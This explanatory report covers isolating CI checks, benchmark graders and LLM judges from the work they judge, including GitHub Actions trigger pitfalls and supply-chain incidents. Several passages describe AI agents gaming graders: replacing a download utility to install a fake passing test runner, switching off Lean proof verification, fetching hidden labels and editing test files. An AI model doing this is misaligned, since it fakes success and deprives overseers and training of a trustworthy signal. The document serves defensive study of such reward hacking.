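# Isolating Automated Review and Grading from the Code or Model Being Checked

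## How automated checks and graders reach a verdict

An automated check is a program that examines a piece of work and returns a verdict, which may be a pass or fail, a score, or an approval. Software teams have long used these checks to decide which code changes enter a product. AI developers also use them to test whether an AI agent (a language model that works through tools such as a command line) has solved a task, and to compute the signal that steers a model's training. In this report, *artefact* means the piece of work being checked, which may be a code change, an agent's solution or a single answer from a model.

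Most verdicts have consequences. A *gate* is a rule that lets an artefact proceed only after a given verdict, such as a project's rule that no code is accepted until its tests pass. Because gates spare people from inspecting everything by hand, a wrong verdict may go unnoticed. A *false pass*, the error of most concern here, is a passing verdict on an artefact that lacks the property the check looks for. False passes have many causes, including bad tests. Isolation addresses those caused by an author, human or machine, who can alter the check or see what it needs to keep hidden. Whether an author can do either depends on details that are easy to overlook, such as which copy of a file a program reads and whose credentials it runs with.

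### From pull request to merge

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a benchmark grades AI agents, using the example of adding a feature to ABS. ABS is a small scripting language whose interpreter (the program that runs ABS scripts) is written in Go. The feature is slicing with a step, as in Python, so that `"abcdef"[::2]` picks out every second letter and returns `"ace"`. A human contributor would normally propose it through a pull request.

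The project keeps its code in a *repository*, a set of files together with the history of changes to them. Each entry in that history is a *commit*, and a *branch* is a named line of commits. The contributor writes the feature on a separate branch, the *head branch*, and then opens a *pull request*, which asks the project to merge the head branch into the *base branch*, the one the change would alter. The term comes from GitHub, a hosting service for repositories. The contributor needs only their own account to put commits on the head branch. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, small teams and companies tend to give contributors push access to one shared repository, which holds both branches. Open-source projects more often have outsiders keep the head branch in a *fork*, a copy to which they can push without the original project's permission.

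According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the service next creates a simulated *merge commit*, a snapshot of the repository as it would be after an immediate merge, and refreshes it whenever either branch changes. If the branches conflict, there is no such snapshot until someone resolves the conflict. The merge commit combines both branches, so if only the contributor has edited a file, it contains the contributor's version.

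Opening the pull request also starts the tests. GitHub Actions, GitHub's built-in automation service, looks in the repository for *workflows*, which are files that specify which checks to run and how. Each workflow is divided into jobs and each job into steps, where a step is either a script or a reusable package of commands. ABS would need only one job, with three steps to fetch the code, build the interpreter and run the tests. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that with the usual trigger for pull requests, the service takes the workflow file from the merge commit. With a different trigger, it takes the file from the *default branch*, the repository's main branch. The code to be tested also comes from the merge commit, unless the workflow specifies otherwise. The tests therefore run on the merged result and not on the head branch alone, as GitHub's *Events that trigger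 workflows* points out.

The job runs on a fresh virtual machine. GitHub creates a new access token for every job and limits it to the one repository. The token expires when the job ends, which is after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. For a pull request from a fork, the token is read-only, and GitHub withholds the repository's other secrets, such as a password for a private package registry. A maintainer may also have to approve the run if the contributor is new to the project. These restrictions exist because the job will run a stranger's code and possibly a stranger's workflow file.

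The verdict starts with an ordinary test file, in which one line evaluates `"abcdef"[::2]` with the new interpreter and compares the result with `"ace"`. If every comparison holds, the test program ends with exit code zero, which by convention means success. Any other number fails the step, and normally the job with it. The verdict on the whole change therefore depends on one integer, which GitHub Actions converts into a *status check*, the mark that appears beside the commit.

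A green mark can appear even when no test has run. GitHub's *Status checks* lists conclusions such as success, failure, timed out, neutral and skipped, and says that a skipped job reports success and does not block a merge, even if the project requires the check. The mark also doesn't have to come from the test machine, because anyone with write permission to the repository can set the state of any status check. Administrators can restrict this by accepting a required status only from one app that they name, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*.

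A person usually has to approve the change as well. Administrators can require a certain number of approving reviews from people with write permission before a pull request can be merged into the base branch. The reviewer reads the differences in the changed files and selects "Approve" from their own account. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and an approval from Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, does not count towards the required number.

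Once a pull request has passed the required checks and received the required approvals, someone with write access merges it. A *branch protection rule* enforces these requirements. The rule is a setting of the repository, not a file in it, so a pull request cannot edit it. When a project turns on required status checks, GitHub by default also requires the head branch to be up to date with the base branch, since an older test result may apply to a combination of files that no longer exists. Administrators are exempt from the rule unless the project applies it to them too. After the merge, the base branch contains everything the pull request changed, including the new interpreter code and tests.

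### An agent's solution in a benchmark

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, and the program or model that scores the work is its *grader*. Terminal-Bench is a typical benchmark, with 89 command-line tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of each task as a written instruction, a container (an isolated environment with its own files and programs), a suite of tests, and a reference solution that demonstrates one valid approach. DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer engineering work in software repositories, uses the same task format, and one of its tasks involves stepped slices for ABS.

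The agent receives the instruction and a working copy of the interpreter's source code. It can edit files, run commands and test its own ABS expressions any number of times without affecting the verdict. It needs a connection to the company that serves the underlying model, and for some tasks it also needs network access to download software packages. When the agent stops, a test script runs. The task format comes from a framework named Harbor, which requires the script to write a number to a results file. The framework reads this number to determine whether the attempt succeeded. According to Harbor, it is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure.

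In a pull request, the contributor often writes the new tests. A benchmark supplies its own tests and has to keep the *hidden data*, meaning the expected answers and any unreleased test inputs, from the agent. An agent that finds out that the test expects `"ace"` can make the interpreter return that string for that one expression without building the feature. Some tasks can be graded without running the agent's code. For example, one Terminal-Bench task asks for the winning moves in a picture of a chess position, and the grader can simply read the agent's answer file. But a grader can seldom judge an interpreter without running it. For ABS, the grader has to build and execute the agent's interpreter, so the agent's code is active during grading. Houlamy and colleagues report that Terminal-Bench runs the agent's code for grading in the same container the agent worked in. DeepSWE starts a separate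 environment and applies the agent's changes there before running the tests.

The verdicts on individual tasks then add up to the published score, usually the share of tasks solved. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), for example, a baseline agent solved 21 of 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, a pass rate of 58.33%. With so few tasks, one false pass raises the score by almost three percentage points, which can be enough to change the ranking of two closely matched systems.

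### A model's output and an LLM judge

Tests can show that the interpreter returns `"ace"`, but they are not much use for deciding whether the new documentation page explains slices clearly or whether the code is readable. For properties like these, developers use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores or approves outputs. An AI reviewer that comments on pull requests is a judge in this sense.

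A grading program assembles a prompt from the criteria, the original task and the artefact, then sends it to the judge model. The model replies in text, perhaps a few sentences of reasoning followed by a mark out of five. The program extracts the mark and discards or stores the rest. Some setups instead show the judge two outputs and ask which is better. The files involved are the prompt template and the artefact, and the main credential is a key for the judge model's service. A judge that reviews pull requests also needs a token to post its findings, and sometimes one that can approve them.

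Such a judge differs from a test suite in two ways. It can give the same input a different mark on a second run. It also receives the artefact in the same stream of text as its grading instructions, whereas a test program keeps its own code separate from the values it compares.

Many graders mix both kinds of check. Harbor's toolkit for this computes a separate score for each group of criteria, and one of its examples gives 0.75 for correctness, 1.0 for structure and 0.6 for quality. Each group's score is a weighted average. If a criterion of weight 3 scores 1 and a criterion of weight 1 scores 0, the group gets (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.75. The weights therefore determine how much a high score from a lenient judge can make up for a failed test.

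### The score as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, the score is also used to train the model and is called the *reward*. The model makes several attempts at a task, the grader scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If three of eight attempts at the slice task get a 1 and the other five get a 0, the update makes whatever those three did more likely, and the algorithm has no information about how they earned the 1.

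Often the same grader produces both the benchmark score and the training reward. The code in Uni-Agent's *Task and Reward*, part of the documentation for a framework that runs software agents, puts a single score into two fields of its result, "accuracy" and "reward". For the framework's built-in tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, the program that computes this score writes an evaluation script into the agent's sandbox and runs the tests there. A benchmark grader can thus supply the training signal without any code changes, and any weakness in the grader carries over into training.

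### A change that edits its own test

Suppose the contributor's pull request adds the slice feature and also edits the workflow that builds the interpreter and runs the tests. The edit may have a good reason, such as new code that needs a later version of Go than the workflow names. But an edit to the same file could also remove the step that runs the tests. The job would then succeed even if `"abcdef"[::2]` did not return `"ace"`, and the green mark would be a false pass.

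Changes of this sort are uncommon, but AI agents make them too. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, examined 8,031 pull requests in which AI agents had changed files in YAML, the format that workflows use. Files that configure automated building, testing and deployment accounted for 3.25% of the agents' changes, and 96.77% of the edits to such files concerned GitHub Actions. Projects merged 67.77% of the pull requests with such edits, compared with 71.80% of the rest. This suggests that projects accept agents' edits to their automation almost as readily as agents' other work. The counts do not separate edits to the workflow that tested the change from edits to other workflows, and they are not evidence of bad intent.

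Which parts of the check can the author of such a pull request reach? The workflow file is the obvious candidate, but the check also depends on the test files, the tools those tests call, the machine they run on, the job's token, the status report and the approval. For an agent in a benchmark, the corresponding parts are the container, the expected answers and the results file. For a model before an LLM judge, they are the contents of the prompt and the choice of the judge. Engineers have several ways to put such parts out of an author's reach:

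- A project can run the check from a version of the code that it has already approved, so that a pull request's edits to the check do not apply to that same pull request.
- It can bar authors, and the bots and second accounts they control, from supplying the approval their own change needs.
- It can limit what an AI reviewer reads from a submission, because the author writes that text and may use it to sway the reviewer.
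- A benchmark can hold the expected answers and make the final decision outside the environment that the agent's code controls.
- A developer can place the same barrier around the grader during training, when a model has a great many attempts in which to stumble on a flaw.
- A developer can have one model generate the work and another evaluate it, which helps only as far as the second model's errors differ from the first's.

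## Why a check must not be controlled by what it checks

All of these measures are meant to ensure that an artefact affects the verdict only through the property being checked. In the ABS pull request, that property is correct slicing. A contributor should be able to turn a red mark green by repairing the slicing code, but not by editing the workflow and leaving the code broken.

### What control means

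An author *controls* a check to the extent that they can use access to some part of it to change its verdict without making the artefact better or worse. If the check runs the artefact's code, the author can gain that access later, through the code.

This definition excludes an author who reads a failing test, finds the bug and fixes it, because the verdict changes only through an improvement to the artefact. It also excludes false passes caused by gaps in the tests. For example, an interpreter that slices strings correctly and arrays wrongly may pass because no test covers arrays. The author has not tampered with the check, and the remedy is a better test. But access includes reading as well as writing, as when an agent finds out that the test expects `"ace"`.

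The author of the work being checked might gain access to the check's code, configuration, runtime environment, inputs or report. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether coding agents can act like staff engineers, has at least one safeguard for each.

| Part of the check | What an author with access could do | Safeguard in *sudo L7* |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Replace the grading program | Compare the program's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with that of the official release |
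| Configuration | Add settings that hide some edits from the grader | Ignore the repository's own settings when collecting the agent's changes |
| Environment | Leave a program running that interferes with grading | Stop leftover processes before grading starts |
| Inputs | Read the marking criteria | Copy the criteria into the container only after the agent has finished |
| Report | Write a passing grade into the results file | Take the grade from the grader's own output, and not from a file the agent could modify |

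Some of these parts can arrive inside the artefact. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for detecting reward hacking in benchmark runs, describes a task in which an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can verify. The grader ran in its own environment and rebuilt the project from scratch. But the agent's files contained a setting that switched off part of Lean's verification, and the agent then supplied an invalid proof. The run received full marks. Running the grader separately did not prevent this, because the setting arrived in the submission, the one channel the agent was supposed to use, and the grader let the submission configure it.

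Access can also be indirect. Houlamy and colleagues describe an agent that replaced a download utility in a Terminal-Bench container. When the test setup later called that utility, it installed a test runner that reported success whether or not the agent had solved the task. The agent did not need to edit any tests. In their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder explain that to find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever read a file, one has to ask whether he has access to it, whether he may change who has access, whether he may change who may change that, and so on. By the same reasoning, a contributor who can't edit a workflow but can edit the list of people allowed to edit it still controls the check.

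An evaluator with a clean copy of a check can measure some of this. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning engineering tasks, compares the score a run reports with a true score, computed with copies of the evaluation code that the agent cannot alter. It also looks for changes in the evaluator's hash and logs attempts to read the test data. If the two scores differ but there is no sign of tampering or leakage, it labels the run inconclusive. The logs are necessary because an agent that had read the test data could do well on both scores, so comparing them might not reveal the leakage.

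### Why a controlled verdict is no evidence

A pass is useful only if good code or a good model is more likely to receive it than a bad one. An author who controls the check can get a pass for bad work too, which removes that difference, so the pass is no evidence that the work is good.

In one benchmark task that Zheng and colleagues studied, the agent had to work out which records in a telecom company's data referred to the same entity. In one run, it used the files it had received to build a program that did this. In another, it found the hidden labels in the task's public repository, downloaded them and converted them into the required format. Both runs passed and got the same reward, so someone who sees only the reward can't tell in which run the agent did the work.

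Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the loss. Suppose a check receives 1,000 artefacts, 800 of them good, and passes 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 760 good artefacts and 20 bad ones pass, so an artefact that passes has a 760/780 = 97.4% chance of being good. Now suppose some of the bad artefacts force a pass, while the rest still pass 10% of the time.

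| Bad artefacts that force a pass | Good artefacts that pass | Bad artefacts that pass | Chance that a passing artefact is good | Chance that a failing artefact is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 20 | 97.4% | 18.2% |
| Half | 760 | 110 | 87.4% | 30.8% |
| All | 760 | 200 | 79.2% | 100% |

In the last row, an artefact that passes the check is slightly less likely to be good than an unchecked one. Before the check, 80% of the artefacts are good, but the check rejects 5% of the good ones and none of the bad ones.

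The same calculation is easier to generalise in terms of odds. The odds that an artefact is good start at 4 to 1. A pass multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, the pass rate of good artefacts divided by that of bad ones. Without control this ratio is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5, so the odds rise to 38 to 1. If a share *f* of the bad artefacts force a pass, the ratio becomes

0.95 / (0.10 + 0.90 × *f*)

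which is about 1.7 when *f* is one half and 0.95 when *f* is 1. It reaches exactly 1, the point at which a pass carries no information, when *f* is about 94%. If the authors of good artefacts forced passes too, everything would pass, the ratio would again be 1, and a pass would leave the chance at 80%.

This loss is hard to notice from the outside because the overall pass rate in the example rises from 78% to 87% to 96%, which looks like an improvement in the submissions. Forcing a pass half the time is realistic for authors who try. Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents write 429 submissions designed to pass by tampering with the grading, and the benchmarks' own graders accepted 230 of them (54%). That figure does not show how often authors attempt this.

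### The principle in computer security and accounting

The problem predates automated code review. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) found that the available systems could not do this safely, because their designers had assumed a benign environment and built controls only to contain accidents. A hostile user who could run programs might modify the operating system and suspend the controls that applied to him.

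Anderson recommended building on the idea of a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what its user may do. He set three requirements for any implementation:

- It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise its decisions are worthless.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can bypass it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements.
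- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

He then applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But programs needed the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and the operating system mostly ran with that confinement suspended, so the monitor was not always in force. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

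The same dilemma applies to a grader that runs in the agent's container. Its verdict depends on the shell, the compiler and every other tool the tests call. If these tools do not count as part of the grader, the agent can use them to bypass it. If they do, the grader includes all the software in the container, which nobody has verified and the agent was free to alter.

Saltzer and Schroeder included similar requirements in their list of eight design principles, along with *separation of privilege*. This principle holds that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, provided that different people or programs hold the keys, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the command. Requiring somebody else to approve a pull request follows the same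 principle. Another of their principles is to minimise the mechanisms that users share, because each one is a possible path for information between them. A container that an agent and its grader both use is one such mechanism.

Business computing has a related rule, *separation of duty*, which divides a sensitive transaction among several people so that, for example, the clerk who enters an invoice cannot also approve its payment. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) included this rule in an integrity policy based on commercial practice. They observed that most discussions of security were about secrecy, whereas companies care most about whether their records are correct. Their formal rules are only one way to express separation of duty. Nash and Poland examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that enforced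 a sensible form of it but did not satisfy Clark and Wilson's rules.

A field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat gives some idea of what such separation achieves. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the auditors systematically reported values just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the experiment assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. These auditors reported more truthfully and falsely reported far fewer plants as compliant. The treatment also included repeat measurements to catch false readings, so the improvement is not due to the separation alone. The plants in this group also polluted less. This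 suggests that a check outside the author's control can also raise the share of good artefacts, which the Bayesian example holds fixed at 80%.

### Honest authors and accidental changes

Most authors are honest, and a team whose members know one another may find these precautions excessive. They are partly right. If only 5% of bad artefacts force a pass, the chance that a passing artefact is good falls from 97.4% to 96.3%, which is a small loss for an ordinary project with ordinary tests.

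Keeping a check out of the control of what it checks matters more as the tests improve. If better tests let through only 1% of the bad artefacts instead of 10%, 2 of the 200 bad artefacts pass when none can control the check. If 5% can force a pass, about 12 get through, six times as many. About 10 of those 12 are forced passes, which better tests would not remove. Forced passes are also unlikely to be a random sample of bad artefacts, since an author who is hiding a back door has more reason to tamper than one who has overlooked a bug.

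It is unclear how often AI agents force a check to pass. Zheng and colleagues had people examine 456 benchmark runs, drawn from more than 31,000, and found reward hacking in 69% of the 456. Some of these runs came from researchers deliberately trying to elicit reward hacking, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents do it in normal use. Forced passes can also become more common when the check's verdict is used as a training reward.

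Honest authors can also alter a check without meaning to. Houlamy and colleagues compared their own grader with the original ones on work by agents whose only instruction was to solve the tasks. The results differed in 18 of 1,374 comparisons. In twelve of these, the agent had changed the test files to fit its own code or added tests that did not compile, and the original grader ran whatever test files it found. Programmers often update tests along with code, so these changes need not reflect bad intent. They affected less than 1% of the comparisons, but such changes can let a faulty solution pass or, if a test file doesn't compile, cause a sound one to fail.

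In five other cases, the original grader counted tests that had crashed as passed. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned against this kind of design. If a mechanism grants access unless it finds a reason to refuse, a mistake in it may go unnoticed because it lets something through. When the mechanism instead requires a reason to grant access, a mistake tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains. A grader should therefore require evidence of success, not just the absence of a reported failure.

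The possibility of accidents strengthens the case for isolation, because isolation doesn't require anyone to judge motives. If a project always runs its own approved test files, an edit to the tests has equally little effect on the verdict whether it was honest or dishonest.

### Who checks the checker

Isolating a check means trusting whoever wrote it instead of whoever made the code or model being checked, but the check may also be faulty or malicious. A second check on the first would need its own check, and so on without end.

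The best-known example of this problem is a tampered compiler that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler turns source code into a form a computer can run. When Thompson's compiled the Unix login program, it added a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have spotted this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source code, and the tampered compiler would still put them into every new version. Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code protects against a program built with untrusted tools. According to Schneier, in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Thompson tried this on a real victim, who did not notice even when inspecting the compiled programs, because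 the compiler had also tampered with the inspection tool.

Anderson had already asked for compilers that were either certified or open to independent verification of their output. Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, offered a practical method of independent verification. The reviewer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the final output with the suspect compiler's executable. If the two are identical, the executable matches its source. To escape detection, an attacker would have to tamper with both compilers in compatible ways.

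Diverse double-compiling always leaves some tool or person that one has to trust. After Wheeler extended the method in a 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Evron (2009) objected in a mailing-list thread with the same title that the chain of trust continues beyond the compiler until one takes something on blind faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" can reasonably cover many other components too. This widens what the method can examine but does not end the chain. Thompson suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software.

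However, the principle requires only that the author of an artefact has no access to the check that judges it, not that the regress ends. A maintainer's test script may well contain mistakes. But if the contributor can't change it, those mistakes are the same whatever the contributor submits, and a pass remains evidence as long as the script rejects bad artefacts more often than good ones. Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small limits how much one has to take on trust.

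### An isolated check can still test the wrong thing

A check can be flawed even if the author of the work has no access to it. Zheng and colleagues examined six standard isolation mechanisms, each used alone, against seven ways a score's integrity can fail. Grading in a separate environment removed most of the exposure to four of the seven. None of the six mechanisms reduced the risk that an error counts as a pass or that the criterion fails to capture the task. Houlamy and colleagues found that in at least 34 of 180 benchmark tasks, the tests accepted work that did not solve the task.

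In the Bayesian example, a test so loose that 55% of bad artefacts pass weakens a pass as evidence exactly as much as letting half of them control their own checks. Preventing that control is therefore necessary for a useful verdict, but not sufficient.

A maintainer can estimate the error rate of a loose but isolated test by running it on solutions known to be wrong and counting how many pass. The estimate should apply roughly to the next submission too, although an author who studies the test and writes something to exploit it will pass more often than the estimate suggests. If the submission controls the test, the same count is of little use, because the error rate depends on what the next author decides to do.

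## Running the check from the approved version of the code

Maintainers can measure and tighten a loose test only if the test that runs is the one they wrote. In the ABS pull request, a different test may run, because the contributor edited the workflow along with the slicing code. The most direct fix is to run the workflow from a version the maintainers have already accepted. The contributor's edit then takes effect only for later pull requests, after someone has approved and merged it.

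### Which copy of the workflow runs

A workflow file lists the events that trigger it. GitHub has two main triggers for pull requests, `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`. Both respond to the same events, such as someone opening a pull request, but GitHub loads the workflow file from a different place for each.

With `pull_request`, the usual trigger, GitHub takes the workflow from the merge commit. The workflow's first step is normally `actions/checkout`, GitHub's package for copying a repository's files onto the machine, which also copies the merge commit by default. The workflow and the code it checks therefore both include the contributor's edits, so a contributor could delete the test step. If the contributor works in a fork, the job can do little to the repository, because it gets only a read-only token and no other secrets.

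With `pull_request_target`, GitHub takes the workflow from the default branch, where the test step still exists. `actions/checkout` also copies the default branch unless configured otherwise, so none of the contributor's code runs. GitHub therefore considers it safe to give the job a token that can write to the repository, along with the repository's and organisation's secrets. The trigger is meant for tasks such as labelling pull requests from forks, which require write permission but not the contributor's code.

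The restrictions on `pull_request` apply only to pull requests from forks. If the head branch is in the same repository, the job can use the repository's secrets, according to GitHub Security Lab. The reasoning is that anyone who can push to the repository is already trusted. But the workflow file comes from the merge commit, so an employee or an AI agent with push access can rewrite the check and run it with those secrets.

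### Protecting the credentials and protecting the verdict

The `pull_request` trigger protects a project's credentials from strangers, but it doesn't make the check's result trustworthy. A contributor can delete the test step and still get a passing result.

GitHub Security Lab found that some maintainers had made the opposite mistake. They had switched to `pull_request_target`, left `actions/checkout` at its default and told the workflow to build the project and run its tests, so it retested the existing code for every pull request. The credentials were safe and contributors could not tamper with the check, but their code had no effect on the result. Good and bad pull requests were equally likely to pass, so the likelihood ratio described in the Bayesian example was 1.

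| Set-up | Source of the workflow | Code under test | Credentials within reach of the submitted code | Can the author change the verdict without improving the code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` from a fork | Merge commit | Merge commit | A read-only token | Yes, by editing the workflow |
| `pull_request` from the same repository | Merge commit | Merge commit | Secrets, and possibly a token that can write | Yes, by editing the workflow |
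| `pull_request_target`, default checkout | Default branch | Default branch | None, because the submitted code does not run | No, but improving the code does not change it either |
| `pull_request_target`, told to copy and run the pull request | Default branch | Pull request | Secrets, and usually a token that can write | Yes, by misusing the token |

In the last row, an attacker who steals a credential can also forge the verdict, because anyone who can write to a repository can set the state of its status checks. *Check your GitHub repos* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a campaign that did this with credentials stolen in other ways. Starting on 10 November 2026, an attacker used 4,837 compromised accounts to push malicious code into repositories. The code ran in more than 1,800 of them, where it collected more secrets and forged passing status checks to get past branch protection. An approved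 workflow on the default branch did not prevent this, because the attacker could forge a pass without running it.

### An approved version may be out of date

Until December 2025, `pull_request_target` took the workflow from the pull request's base branch. Maintainers had approved that branch too, but the person who opened the pull request chose which branch was the base. Suppose the ABS maintainers had fixed a flaw in their workflow on the default branch, but an old release branch still contained the flawed file. A contributor could have opened a pull request against the old branch, and GitHub would have run the flawed workflow with the project's secrets.

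According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, attackers exploited outdated workflows in this way in projects whose maintainers believed they had fixed the problem. Since 8 December 2025, the workflow and the default checkout for `pull_request_target` have always come from the latest commit on the default branch, regardless of the pull request's base branch, so a fix made there now covers every branch.

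The same update corrected a related rule. A GitHub project can keep some secrets in an *environment*, such as one for publishing releases, and restrict that environment to certain branches. For pull requests, GitHub used to check this restriction against the head branch, which the contributor creates and names. It now checks against the reference that the job runs from, which is the default branch for `pull_request_target`.

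In both cases, the contributor had been choosing an input to a security decision without editing any file. Running the approved version therefore has to mean running one version that the project selects. The drawback is that a project that maintains several releases has to write a single workflow that suits all of them, or have the workflow check the base branch and adapt to it.

### When a trusted workflow runs submitted code

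Many maintainers want to test a contributor's code and use a secret in the same job, for example because the tests download a package from a private registry. `pull_request_target` supplies the secret, and one extra line makes `actions/checkout` copy the pull request instead of the default branch. Copying the files is harmless, but the next step builds the project or runs its tests, and the contributor wrote some of the code that step executes. That code then runs on a machine that holds the project's credentials. Security researchers call this a *pwn request*, after a slang word for taking over a computer.

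A pwn request is an instance of the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In the classic example, a compiler had permission to write to a directory that contained billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the records. In a pwn request, the approved workflow likewise runs with the token that GitHub issued for it. The mistake is letting the contributor's files determine what the workflow does with its authority.

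Leaving secrets out of the workflow does not fully solve this. GitHub Security Lab points out that the job's own token is still on the machine, where any running program may be able to read it. A maintainer can reduce the damage by limiting the token's permissions, but then has to be sure that no step needs more.

#### Reading code and running it

A trusted workflow can safely handle a contributor's files if it treats them purely as data. GitHub Security Lab's examples are searching the source for a pattern, comparing it with the existing version and reformatting it. The ABS maintainers could use `pull_request_target` to check that every new Go file begins with a licence notice. The workflow would come from the default branch and read the contributor's files without running them, so the contributor would have to add the notice to make a failing check pass. For a check like this, running the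 approved version protects both the credentials and the verdict.

It is often hard to tell whether a step only reads the submitted files. Installing a project's dependencies can run scripts that come with them, and build tools take settings from whatever directory they start in. Reformatting is safe only if the formatter ignores settings in the submission, because some formatters load code that those settings name. The invalid Lean proof described earlier similarly passed because the grader applied a setting in the submission. `actions/checkout` normally puts the files into the directory where later commands run, so a maintainer who only wants to inspect them can have it use a separate directory. This makes a trusted command less likely to pick up an untrusted setting.

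Ordinary text can also be run as code. If a workflow inserts a comment or the title of a pull request into a shell command, the shell may run part of that text as another command. The danger therefore depends on what the receiving program does with the material, whether or not the contributor submitted it as code. Instruction files for AI reviewers need care for the same reason.

### Incidents from 2024 to 2026

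*De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) describes several attacks that reached users through PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. Fiedler and Larson both work on security for the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, and Larson wrote the registry's analysis of the first attack.

That attack, in December 2024, hit Ultralytics, a developer of image-recognition software. The attacker entered through a `pull_request_target` workflow and poisoned the build cache, a store of files that later runs reuse to save time. Malicious releases then appeared on PyPI. Because otherwise unrelated runs can share a cache, a release workflow can come from approved code and still build from files an attacker supplied. GitHub has since limited `pull_request_target` workflows to read-only access to the default branch's cache, although a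 project can turn this restriction off.

In March 2026, attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, and Telnyx, a library for a telephone and messaging service. An API token had leaked through Trivy, a tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. The security company StepSecurity traced the compromise of Trivy to a `pull_request_target` workflow that someone had exploited three weeks earlier. The flaw in how Trivy handled pull requests thus reached users of LiteLLM and Telnyx, and could have done so even if both projects had configured their own triggers correctly.

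In April 2026, an attacker compromised elementary-data, a tool for monitoring data, by posting a comment, without the project running a contributor's code. One of the project's workflows started whenever someone commented on an issue or pull request, and it put the comment's text straight into a shell script. This let the attacker run commands with a token that could write to the repository. The attacker committed a malicious file and pushed a release tag, and the project's own release process published the result.

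In the elementary-data attack, GitHub ran the workflow as the maintainers had approved it. Fiedler and Larson don't blame the incidents on carelessness, and note that the unsafe version of a workflow file differs from the safe one by one line. That seems fair, and it is also a reason not to rely on reviewers to notice the line. But these incidents involved lost credentials. We can learn little from them about how often a contributor quietly removes a test to get a change merged, since that leaves no malicious package to find.

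### Separating the tests from the credentials

The standard remedy for a pwn request is to split the work between two workflows so that the contributor's code and the project's secrets are never on the same machine. The first workflow uses the `pull_request` trigger, runs the contributor's code without secrets, and saves the results to a file. When it finishes, the `workflow_run` trigger starts the second workflow, which comes from the default branch and has the credentials. The second workflow downloads the results and does whatever requires write permission, such as posting the test coverage as a comment.

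The second workflow has to treat the downloaded file as possibly written by the contributor. GitHub Security Lab considers it safe to read a number from the file or to post text from it as a comment, but not to run a program that the first workflow built, because that would still allow a pwn request, only one step later.

In GitHub Security Lab's example, the first workflow saves the pull request's number, and the second posts a comment on the pull request with that number. Converting the saved value to a number ensures that it contains no commands, but a contributor who has edited the first workflow could still save the number of someone else's pull request. This hardly matters for a friendly comment, but if the second workflow adds a "tests passed" label instead, the label could end up on the wrong pull request. A safer design checks the number against the commit that GitHub itself records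 for the first run.

Some projects run the privileged workflow only after a maintainer labels the pull request as safe to test. However, the contributor can add a commit after the maintainer applies the label and before the workflow fetches the code, so the workflow runs code the maintainer hasn't read. GitHub Security Lab recommends labels only as a temporary fix. Tying the maintainer's approval to a specific commit would prevent the workflow from running later, unreviewed commits, but the maintainer could still overlook something in the approved one.

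The two-workflow design protects the credentials, but the contributor can still control the verdict. The results come from a `pull_request` run, whose workflow the contributor can edit, so a line in the results file reporting that all tests passed is only as reliable as the contributor. If the trusted second workflow turns that line into an approval or an official status, it does so without having tested the claim.

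To protect the verdict as well, ABS would need an arrangement along these lines:

1. A workflow that the contributor cannot edit starts a job with a read-only token and no secrets.
2. The job copies the merge commit, then replaces the existing test files with the versions from the default branch.
3. It builds the interpreter and runs the approved tests. It runs the contributor's new tests separately and reports them under another name.
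4. A second job, on another machine, does anything that needs credentials.

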